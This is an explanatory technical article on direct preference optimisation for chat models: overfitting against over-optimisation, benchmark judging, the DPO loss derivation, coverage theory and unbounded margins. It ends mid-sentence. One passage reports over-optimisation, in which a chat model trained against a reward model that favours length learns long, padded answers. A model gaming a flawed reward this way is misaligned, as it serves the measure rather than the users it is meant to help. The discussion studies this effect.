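# Direct preference optimisation and overfitting: whether the standard warnings apply to preference-tuned chat models

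## What overfitting means, and how a chat model's quality is measured

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, is a method for training chat models, the language models that answer users' messages. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one labelled better (the chosen response) and one labelled worse (the rejected response). DPO is an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a separate reward model to the pairs and then train the chat model to score well on it. DPO trains the chat model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

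A model trained with DPO will often rank every training pair correctly after one or two passes through the data. Elsewhere in machine learning, a perfect training score suggests that the model has memorised its examples, and the usual advice is to stop training earlier. Yet *ZEPHYR* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) reports that the chat model Zephyr-7B reached perfect training accuracy with no apparent harm to its chat scores. Whether this is surprising depends on what "overfitting" means and what the chat scores measure.

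### How a model scores a response

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities:

$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens. A three-token response with token probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, so the product can become extremely small. For 200 tokens at 0.5 each it is about $6\times10^{-61}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Lambert's *Course Prereqs* gives this as one reason for working with logarithms, and the other is that a logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is easier to differentiate. The log-probability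 of that 200-token response is −138.6. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and a value closer to zero means a more probable response.

These numbers are small even for a good answer, because most prompts have many good answers and the model spreads its probability over all of them.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual step before preference training, adjusts the model to make a set of example responses more probable. The loss, which is the number that training reduces, is the negative log-probability of the response tokens, often averaged per token. Preference training uses pairs of responses, and its loss is low when the model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. Tunstall and colleagues trained for one to three epochs at each of the two stages.

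### The standard warning

Training loss alone cannot show whether a model has learned anything general, because a model that memorised every example would also have a low training loss. Developers therefore also compute the loss on held-out data, which they keep out of training. They often split this data into a validation set, for decisions such as when to stop training, and a test set for the final score. The training, validation and test sets must be truly separate. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI split the data for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, by user, so that nobody with prompts in the training set also had prompts in the validation or test set.

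An invented example shows the textbook pattern:

| Epoch | Training loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 1.41 |

Both losses fall up to epoch 2, so what the model learns carries over to new examples. After that, the training loss keeps falling while the held-out loss rises, because the model is fitting quirks of the training examples. Overfitting means that performance on the training data improves while performance on unseen data for the same task gets worse. The standard remedy is to keep the model with the lowest held-out loss, which here is the one from epoch 2.

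Sometimes the rule works. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, the validation loss on the programming benchmark HumanEval+ was 0.409 after one epoch, 0.389 after two, 0.444 after three and 0.501 after five. The researchers also scored the intermediate models on solving the programming problems, counting a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts passed. The epoch with the lowest loss was among the best by this measure.

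*Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) has the same curve and a less comfortable result. Researchers there trained a language model on real people's comments, together with labels for the stance each person took. Mean validation loss per token fell from 4.35 to 2.51 in the first epoch, then crept up to 2.67 by the third while training loss went on falling. In terms of probability, the typical token of an unseen comment went from about 1.3% to 8.1% and back to 6.9%. But at predicting stances the selected models managed 19.50% accuracy, against 27.78% for the model without this training. A large improvement in held-out loss came with a worse result on the thing the researchers wanted. (The trained model also produced more unusable labels, which count as errors.)

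The mismatch can also run the other way. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers reported a version of the Zephyr puzzle in a different kind of training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT). InstructGPT's SFT models overfitted on validation loss after one epoch, yet more epochs improved both the reward model's scores and human ratings. The researchers trained for 16 epochs. The two measures differ plausibly because SFT loss penalises any departure from the example's exact wording, while human raters don't require answers to match it.

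The held-out loss can still reveal harm that current task scores miss. In the experiments of *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), extra epochs of SFT kept raising task scores while the validation loss climbed steeply, and the overtrained models gained less from the reinforcement learning that followed.

A reward model can overfit preference data quickly. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, with each response in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, a single epoch overfit the reward model. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, which improved validation accuracy considerably. The labels were also noisy, since labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A perfect training score on such data is therefore suspect, because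 the model must have learned some labels that another labeller would have reversed.

### Overfitting and over-optimisation

Much of the dispute about DPO comes from using the word "overfitting" for two different failures. *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, separates them. Overfitting concerns a single task measured on two sets of data. In over-optimisation, the measure keeps improving while the quality it stands for gets worse.

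If a reward model gives slightly too much credit for length, a chat model trained against it will learn to write long, padded answers. Its reward will rise on held-out prompts as well as training prompts, so the usual check for overfitting will not reveal the problem. More held-out data of the same kind would not help, because the model has generalised well to a flawed target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton demonstrated the pattern in a 2023 experiment, which Lambert summarises in *Lecture 9*. Collecting human judgements throughout training was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label the comparisons instead. They fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to those labels and trained language models against only the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores for the same responses rose and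 then fell.

Researchers often plot such curves against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, rather than against training steps. To estimate it, they sample many responses from the trained model. For each response, they take its log-probability under the trained model and subtract its log-probability under the reference model, the frozen copy from before preference training. The average of these differences estimates the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models have identical distributions. If the reference model gives two possible answers 50% each and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)\approx0.37$. A large value means that training changed the model a lot, for better or worse.

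Tunstall and colleagues wrote that Zephyr-7B would "strongly overfit", and the evidence they gave was its perfect training accuracy. By Lambert's definition that is suggestive but not sufficient, since performance on held-out pairs would also have to get worse. (Lambert was one of Zephyr's co-authors, so this looks more like loose usage than a disagreement.)

### What MT-Bench and AlpacaEval test

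The chat scores in this debate come mostly from two benchmarks, both with a language model as the judge.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. In one question, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades the answer to each turn from 1 to 10, and the final score is the average of the 160 grades. In the original results, GPT-4 scored 8.99, GPT-3.5 scored 7.94, and LLaMA-13B, a base model with no chat training, scored 2.61. Changing the grades of 16 answers by one point each moves the final score by 0.1, so a gap of 0.1 or 0.2 between two versions of a model can come from one-point differences on just 16 or 32 of the 160 answers.

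The evidence for trusting GPT-4's grades comes from a comparison with 58 human judges, mostly graduate students. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81%. With ties counted, the figures drop to 60% for GPT-4's single-answer grades (the kind MT-Bench uses) and 63% between humans. Agreement rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Checkpoints from the same training run tend to be closely matched, so GPT-4's grades are probably least reliable for comparing them.

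AlpacaEval has 805 single-turn instructions. The model under test and a fixed baseline model both answer every instruction, and a judge based on GPT-4 compares the two answers (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer, so a model compared with itself scores 50%. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, the software randomises the order of the two answers because judges can favour an answer for its position.

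A win rate depends on the baseline model. The original AlpacaEval used text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and version 2.0 uses the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo. Tunstall and colleagues list GPT-4's win rate as 95.28% against the old baseline, while Dubois and colleagues list it as 23.6% against the new one. Since the judge tends to favour longer answers, Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled win rate. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

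Both benchmarks grade responses that the model generates, whereas the preference loss measures how well it ranks existing responses, often written by other models. Zephyr's pairs, for example, came from a pool of models that included Claude, Falcon and Llama. Suppose a model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −140 and the rejected one −150. The chosen response is then about 22,000 times as probable, but in practice the model will never write either. Learning to rank the pair may improve what the model does write, because the preference behind the label can carry over to other responses, but this isn't guaranteed. Memorising the pair also won't necessarily make the model's own answers worse.

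So there are three questions to ask about DPO. Does it overfit its preference pairs, meaning that performance on held-out pairs declines while performance on the training pairs improves? If it does, do the model's responses get worse? And does the same training harm anything else that a chat benchmark would not detect?

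## How direct preference optimisation differs from RLHF

DPO and RLHF learn from the same kind of data and, in theory, have the same objective. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derived the DPO loss by rearranging the RLHF objective. In practice, the two methods train the chat model on different responses, which matters a good deal for overfitting.

### RLHF step by step

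RLHF usually has three stages. The first, SFT, produces a model that can already answer in roughly the right style. People then compare responses from that model, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. Finally, the chat model generates new responses, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of those the reward model scores highly.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the dataset used for each stage of InstructGPT's training. About 13,000 prompts came with example answers for SFT, and 33,000 came with rankings of several responses for the reward model. The last stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, because the reward model supplied the scores.

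To learn scores from comparisons, developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, a single number, and that the probability of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

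Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response one point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one three points ahead wins 95%. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO relies on this.

Developers usually build the reward model from the SFT model, swapping the final layer for one that outputs a single number. They then train it to give the chosen response $y_c$ a higher score than the rejected response $y_r$. The loss for one pair is the negative log of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the label:

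$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if one point below.

In the reinforcement-learning stage, the developers freeze the reward model and train the chat model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

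Papers in this field call a chat model a policy and write it as $\pi$. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and the reference model is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The first term is the average reward of the trained model's responses. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, and β sets its strength. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of responses on which the reward model is accurate. It also preserves variety, since without it the model might produce only a single high-scoring answer.

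In a single RLHF step, the model writes a response to a prompt, and the reward model scores it at, say, 1.5. The response has a log-probability of −120 under the trained model and −130 under the reference model, so its log-ratio is 10. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty is 0.2, and subtracting it from the score leaves a total of 1.3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, normally proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the weights to make responses with better totals than expected more probable.

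PPO normally needs the chat model, the reference model, the reward model and a fourth network that estimates the expected total reward. The chat model also has to keep generating responses throughout training.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which researchers knew before DPO. For a given reward function $r$, the best policy is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

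The recipe is to take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the results add up to 1. To see why nothing can beat this policy, substitute it into the objective. For a single prompt, the objective for any policy $\pi$ becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r\big)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at $\pi=\pi_r$.

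Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the reference model gives each of them 50%, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1, the best policy gives them 73% and 27%. With β = 0.1, the better answer gets a multiplier of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the best policy gives it 99.995%. A small β therefore allows the model to move far from the reference model for a modest reward.

$Z(x)$ is easy to compute when there are only two answers, but for a real chat model it is a sum over every response the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{940}$ responses of 200 tokens alone. Developers therefore can't use the formula directly, so RLHF uses reinforcement learning to approach the best policy.

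Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The reward is now β times a log-ratio, plus $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is hard to compute but depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so they share this term. It cancels because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two rewards.

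What remains is to replace the unknown best policy with the model in training and put the result into the reward-model loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

RLHF uses the same loss to fit a reward model but scores responses differently. In DPO, the score of a response, called its implicit reward, is β times its log-ratio. The quantity inside the large brackets is the margin, the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Preference accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin.

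Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, log-ratios can express any reward function up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Adding such a term changes neither the preferences a reward function predicts nor its best policy. This result is the basis for describing DPO and RLHF as equivalent, but it concerns what the model can represent, not what it will learn from a limited set of pairs.

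### One pair, worked through

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response in a pair a log-probability of −140 and the rejected one −150. Let β be 0.1, a common value that *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports using for all its DPO runs.

At the start, the model in training is a copy of the reference model, so for every pair both log-ratios are 0, the margin is 0, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=\log 2\approx0.693$. This is true even if the reference model already gives the preferred response a much higher probability, because the DPO loss depends only on the change from the reference model.

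Now suppose training moves the log-probabilities to −138 and −153. The log-ratios are +2 and −3, so the implicit rewards are +0.2 and −0.3 and the margin is 0.5. The loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5)\approx0.474$. It depends only on the gap between the log-ratios, which is 5 here, so log-ratios of −4 and −9 would give the same loss.

How hard the pair pulls on the model depends on the gradient, which gives the direction and size of each adjustment to the weights. Writing $m$ for the margin, the gradient for one pair is

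$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big]$$

Training moves the weights against the gradient. The terms in square brackets therefore push the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected response's down. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the pair becomes correctly ranked:

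| Gap between log-ratios (β = 0.1) | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A pair with a margin of 5 has about one seventy-fifth of its initial weight, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

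DPO's weighting of pairs also causes a problem when labels are noisy. If a labeller picked the worse response by mistake, the margin on that pair may become negative as the model learns the general pattern. The pair's weight then rises above 0.5 while the weights of correctly labelled pairs fall, so late in training the mislabelled pairs can supply a large share of the remaining gradient. The weight on a correctly labelled pair never reaches zero, so increasing its margin always lowers the loss further, however large the margin already is.

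Values of β aren't always comparable between papers. The standard loss sums log-probabilities over all the tokens in a response. A variant for the OLMo family of models, in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response and sets β to 5. If both responses in the worked example have 200 tokens, their log-ratios become +0.01 and −0.015. The margin is then 0.125, a quarter of what the standard loss gives with a β of 0.1, even though β is fifty times larger.

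### What each method trains on

In RLHF, the preference pairs train only the reward model. If it overfits, developers will see this in the held-out loss and can return to an earlier checkpoint before using the reward model to train the chat model. DPO trains the chat model directly on the pairs, so any quirks it memorises are stored in the same weights that generate its answers. Stopping early to limit overfitting also ends the chat model's preference training, even if its answers were still improving.

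A reward model can need careful training, as InstructGPT's did. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that shuffling the pairs of responses led to overfitting within one epoch, because each response could contribute to as many as eight separate updates in a single pass. Keeping each prompt's pairs together avoided this and took less compute, since the reward model ran once per response instead of separately for every pair.

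The researchers also averaged the loss over each prompt's pairs. Without averaging, a prompt with nine ranked responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four, because it produces six times as many pairs (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

Even after these changes, the researchers trained the reward model for just one epoch. Further epochs quickly overfit it, with "obvious deterioration in the validation loss". Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference.

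The researchers checked whether the reward model had learned more than the tastes of particular labellers by dividing the labellers into five groups, training on four at a time and testing on the fifth. The model was 69.6% accurate on the unseen group and 72.4% accurate on validation data from the groups used in training. Both figures are close to the 73% rate at which labellers agreed with one another.

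The chat model itself was trained on different material, which it generated during reinforcement learning. InstructGPT generated about 256,000 responses to those 31,000 unlabelled prompts, roughly eight per prompt. It did this in batches of 512, and the researchers trained it once on each batch before the updated model generated the next. The prompts were reused but the responses were new, which leaves little opportunity to memorise particular responses.

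Fresh responses don't prevent over-optimisation, since their scores still come from an imperfect reward model. InstructGPT's researchers added the KL penalty to limit it.

In standard DPO, the model generates no text during training, so nothing in the training loop depends on what it would currently write. Each epoch uses the same prompts, with the same two responses to each. Because the responses never change, *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* can compute the reference model's log-probabilities for all the pairs before the first update. It then no longer needs to keep the reference model in memory, which saves a good deal of hardware.

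In the original recipe, Rafailov and colleagues describe sampling both responses from the reference model and then labelling them, so the data starts close to the model's own behaviour. But they expected many developers to prefer reusing public datasets, whose responses may come from other models. If the SFT model behind such a dataset is unavailable, they suggest first running SFT on the chosen responses to create a reference model, to reduce its mismatch with the data. Even on-policy data gets out of date as the model changes, though online and iterative versions of DPO collect fresh pairs during training.

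### The coverage argument

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) studied how much the lack of fresh responses matters by asking what coverage each method needs to guarantee that it will get close to the best policy. Coverage is how well the responses in the data represent those that a trained model might write.

Their analysis assumes that the responses in the data come from the reference model. DPO then needs global coverage, which means that there is a number $C$ such that

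$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

for every policy, every prompt and every response. Since a policy could give all its probability to one response, this amounts to requiring that the reference model give every possible response a probability of at least $1/C$. Online RLHF needs only local coverage, where the same kind of bound applies to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. It doesn't matter if the data says nothing about policies further away, because the KL penalty stops the model from going there.

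Their counterexample for DPO has three possible responses, and the reference model only ever gives two of them. Some invented numbers make it concrete:

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Best policy | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A possible DPO result | 54% | 36% | 10% |

All the preference pairs compare A with B. The DPO loss depends on the ratio of A's probability to B's, relative to the same ratio under the reference model. A's probability is to B's as 3 is to 2 under both the best policy and the possible DPO result, so their losses are identical. With β = 0.1, the DPO result's implicit rewards for A and B differ from the best policy's by only about 0.01. Yet the DPO result gives response C, which no labeller has judged, a tenth of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite.

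In RLHF, the model would write response C during training, and the penalty on it would outweigh any finite reward. Song and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores always lie between $-R$ and $R$, the final KL divergence is at most $2R/\beta$. They concede that a reward model able to give C an infinite score would break RLHF as well, but they consider this unrealistic because developers commonly clip or rescale reward scores.

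Real language models never give a response a probability of exactly zero, so a finite $C$ always exists, but it is extremely large. A single 200-token response with a probability of 0.5 per token puts $C$ above $10^{60}$. The bound on DPO's shortfall grows in proportion to $C$, which makes the guarantee too loose to be useful. The corresponding constant for RLHF is never larger, but it can also be huge, and Song and colleagues have to assume that it is reasonably small.

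The theorem concerns the worst model that fits the data under the DPO loss, and ordinary training from the reference model may never produce it. Still, the argument shows that a good score on the preference pairs, even on held-out pairs of the same kind, can't rule out a shift towards responses that appear in none of them.

Song and colleagues tested a remedy called hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled responses from the model. On a task of summarising Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a higher GPT-4 win rate than DPO (50.5% against 44.4%) and a lower KL divergence (49 against 69). A 1.4-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. When they trained the larger model for five epochs, DPO also moved it further from the reference model on validation prompts than HyPO did.

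The general chat experiment trained only the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct. DPO lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75 but raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 26.0% to 28.4%. HyPO scored 8.09 on MT-Bench and 30.7% on AlpacaEval. These results fit the coverage argument, but the experiment tested the added penalty rather than coverage itself. A direct test would compare models trained on datasets with better and worse coverage.

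### DPO in the Olmo 3 pipeline

Developers still use DPO, often alongside reinforcement learning. For example, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The main chat and reasoning models go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, whether a maths answer is correct. Researchers are still studying DPO's settings, and *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) covers different learning rates and values of β.

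The Olmo 3 pairs were built very differently from those in Rafailov and colleagues' original recipe. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the breakdown for the chat model, Olmo 3 Instruct. For 125,000 pairs, the developers used no judge and took the chosen response from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a much smaller model in the same family. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 were multi-turn conversations.

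When the developers gave their reasoning model more SFT on responses from Qwen3 32B, it got worse. When they instead paired such responses with much poorer ones, deliberately taken from a weak model, and trained with DPO, it improved on many benchmarks. SFT can only teach the model to imitate a response, whereas DPO uses the difference between two responses, which can be informative even when the better one is no longer worth imitating.

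For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, DPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 21.8 to 43.3 and accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 65.1% to 79.6%. Reinforcement learning then raised MATH accuracy to 87.3%, while the AlpacaEval score fell to 40.9. The score on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, fell from 20.0 to 18.8 during DPO, then rose to 29.5 with reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues used only one epoch of DPO and tuned the number of preference pairs like a learning rate, because past a certain point more preference training made the model worse.

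## Why the training loss can fall towards zero

A larger margin always lowers the DPO loss on a pair. Unless something counteracts this, the margins will grow as long as training continues and the loss will approach zero. Disagreement among labellers would counteract it, but most preference pairs have only one label.

### What a single label implies

Suppose many people compare the same two responses, and a share $p$ of them prefer the first. If $m$ is the margin of the first response over the second, the average DPO loss over all their labels is

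$$-p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

Raising $m$ lowers the loss on the majority's labels and raises it on the minority's. As Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove, the two effects balance at

$$m=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 80% of people prefer the first response, the best margin is ln 4, about 1.39. At 99%, it is about 4.6. At 100%, there are no minority labels to limit the margin, so it is infinite.

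In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) base a well-known warning about DPO on the case of unanimous labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response is certain to win only if its reward is infinitely higher than the other response's. Dividing the reward gap by β gives the gap between log-ratios, which is still infinite for any β. The best policy therefore gives the rejected response a probability of zero, however large β is.

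With two possible answers and a reference model that gives each of them 50%, the best policy gives the preferred answer these probabilities:

| Share of people who prefer it | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.9999% | 80% | 53.5% |
| 99% | over 99.9999% | 99% | 61.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the first two rows, a large β keeps the policy near the reference model. In the last row β has no effect.

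People rarely all prefer the same response, but a small sample of their preferences can easily be unanimous. Azar and colleagues give the example of a response that 80% of people prefer. If three people label the pair, there is a 51% chance that they all choose that response. If only one person labels it, the sample is bound to be unanimous, and one time in five it favours the worse response. The loss then keeps falling as the model's margin in favour of the worse response grows without limit.

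InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every pair were equally difficult, about 84% of labellers would side with the majority on each pair, and the best margin would be about 1.65. If training keeps increasing the margins far beyond this, the model is fitting more agreement than the labellers showed.

Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect with very small policies. Each policy had three possible actions, A, B and C, and one adjustable number per action. The dataset contained three comparisons, in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. They trained for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.01. The DPO policy ended up always choosing A at every regularisation strength they tried.

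If an action never wins, the same mechanism drives its probability to zero. Azar and colleagues consider this less disruptive but much more common in real data, because a small dataset drawn from a huge space of responses will include many that appear once and lose.

These experiments confirm the algebra, but they are weak evidence about chat models. Their policies don't learn anything like a general preference, such as one for accurate answers, that carries over to new prompts. Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to future work.

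### Why an underfitted reward model protects RLHF

The reward model in RLHF is trained with the same loss on the same pairs, so the reward gaps that minimise its loss are infinite too. Azar and colleagues argue that developers avoid this in practice by regularising the reward model and leaving it underfitted. The reward gaps then stay finite, so the KL penalty can keep the policy close to the reference model.

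DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the learned reward function as an important source of regularisation that DPO removes. The paper is a follow-up by a largely overlapping team at Google DeepMind.

Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy whenever some set of finite rewards minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, even if people's preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. When the labels are unanimous, no finite rewards minimise the loss, so the theorem doesn't apply.

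However, this protection in RLHF comes from how developers train reward models. A reward model trained to convergence on single labels would not provide it. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that developers can also stop a DPO run early.

Early stopping has a drawback, though, because it applies to all the pairs at once. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) analyses a simplified model in which training on a pair of similar responses can reach a degenerate solution. According to the paper, developers who stop early must balance the damage from such pairs against underfitting pairs whose responses differ more clearly.

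### How far a real run gets

The usual reply to Azar and colleagues is that real DPO runs take few steps at low learning rates, so they end long before the margins become extreme. A simple calculation supports this. If training increases a single margin at a rate proportional to its weight in the gradient, $\sigma(-m)$, the time needed to get from zero to $m$ is proportional to $e^m+m-1$. Compared with reaching a margin of 5, reaching 10 takes about 145 times as long, and reaching 15 takes more than 20,000 times as long. A run of one to three epochs will therefore end far from the limit.

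Developers may also have little reason to continue training. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that standard DPO reached its highest win rate within a few hundred steps on Anthropic's HH dataset of human preferences. After that, only response length and KL divergence kept rising.

But even a finite margin can mean a large change in the model's probabilities. With β = 0.1, a margin of 5 means the log-ratios differ by 50, so the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one has grown by a factor of $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$. In the three-action experiment, a change this large would be indistinguishable from the limit.

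For long responses, the same number is less dramatic. If both responses have 200 tokens and the change is spread evenly over all 400, it amounts to 0.125 per token in log-probability, which changes each token's probability by roughly 13%. (It need not be spread evenly, and a few tokens could account for most of it.)

The reply is right that chat models don't reach the limit, but this doesn't show that β is what stops them. In a run that ends well before the loss reaches its minimum, the learning rate and the number of steps also determine how far the model moves from the reference model.

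### Logistic regression on separable data

The same runaway growth occurs in logistic regression, a much older and simpler classification method. It multiplies each feature of an example by a weight and adds the results. The sign of the sum determines the predicted class, and the loss has the same form as DPO's. The data are called separable if some set of weights classifies every training example correctly. Doubling those weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss without changing any prediction, so no finite set of weights is best.

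DPO with single labels is in a similar position. Each pair is an example with the label "the chosen response wins". A chat model has far more weights than a typical dataset has pairs, so it can usually learn to rank every pair as labelled, including the mislabelled ones.

Contradictory labels can keep the training loss from falling towards zero. If the same pair appears twice with opposite labels, no model can satisfy both. Nor can a model satisfy all three labels if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because, as Wills and colleagues note, the differences between scores must add up to zero around any such cycle. With one label for each pair in the cycle, the lowest possible average loss is 0.693, the same as before training, which the model reaches by giving all three pairs a margin of zero. But a dataset with only one pair per prompt contains no cycles.

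Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens to the weights. After $t$ steps of gradient descent, they are

$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t)$$

where $\hat w$ points in the maximum-margin direction, which separates the two classes with the widest possible gap, and $\rho(t)$ is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. The weights therefore grow forever, but ever more slowly, and their direction settles. This happens because an example's pull on the weights shrinks exponentially as its margin grows. Eventually only the examples closest to the boundary, the support vectors, have any influence.

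The predictions depend only on the direction of the weights. The loss falls roughly in proportion to $1/t$, while the error in the direction shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log t$. As *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) also notes, a classifier can therefore keep changing, and perhaps improving, long after it has classified every training example correctly. One reason to expect improvement is that standard theoretical bounds predict better performance on new data for classifiers with larger margins relative to the size of their weights, as *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains.

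Soudry and colleagues observed a similar pattern in a neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs:

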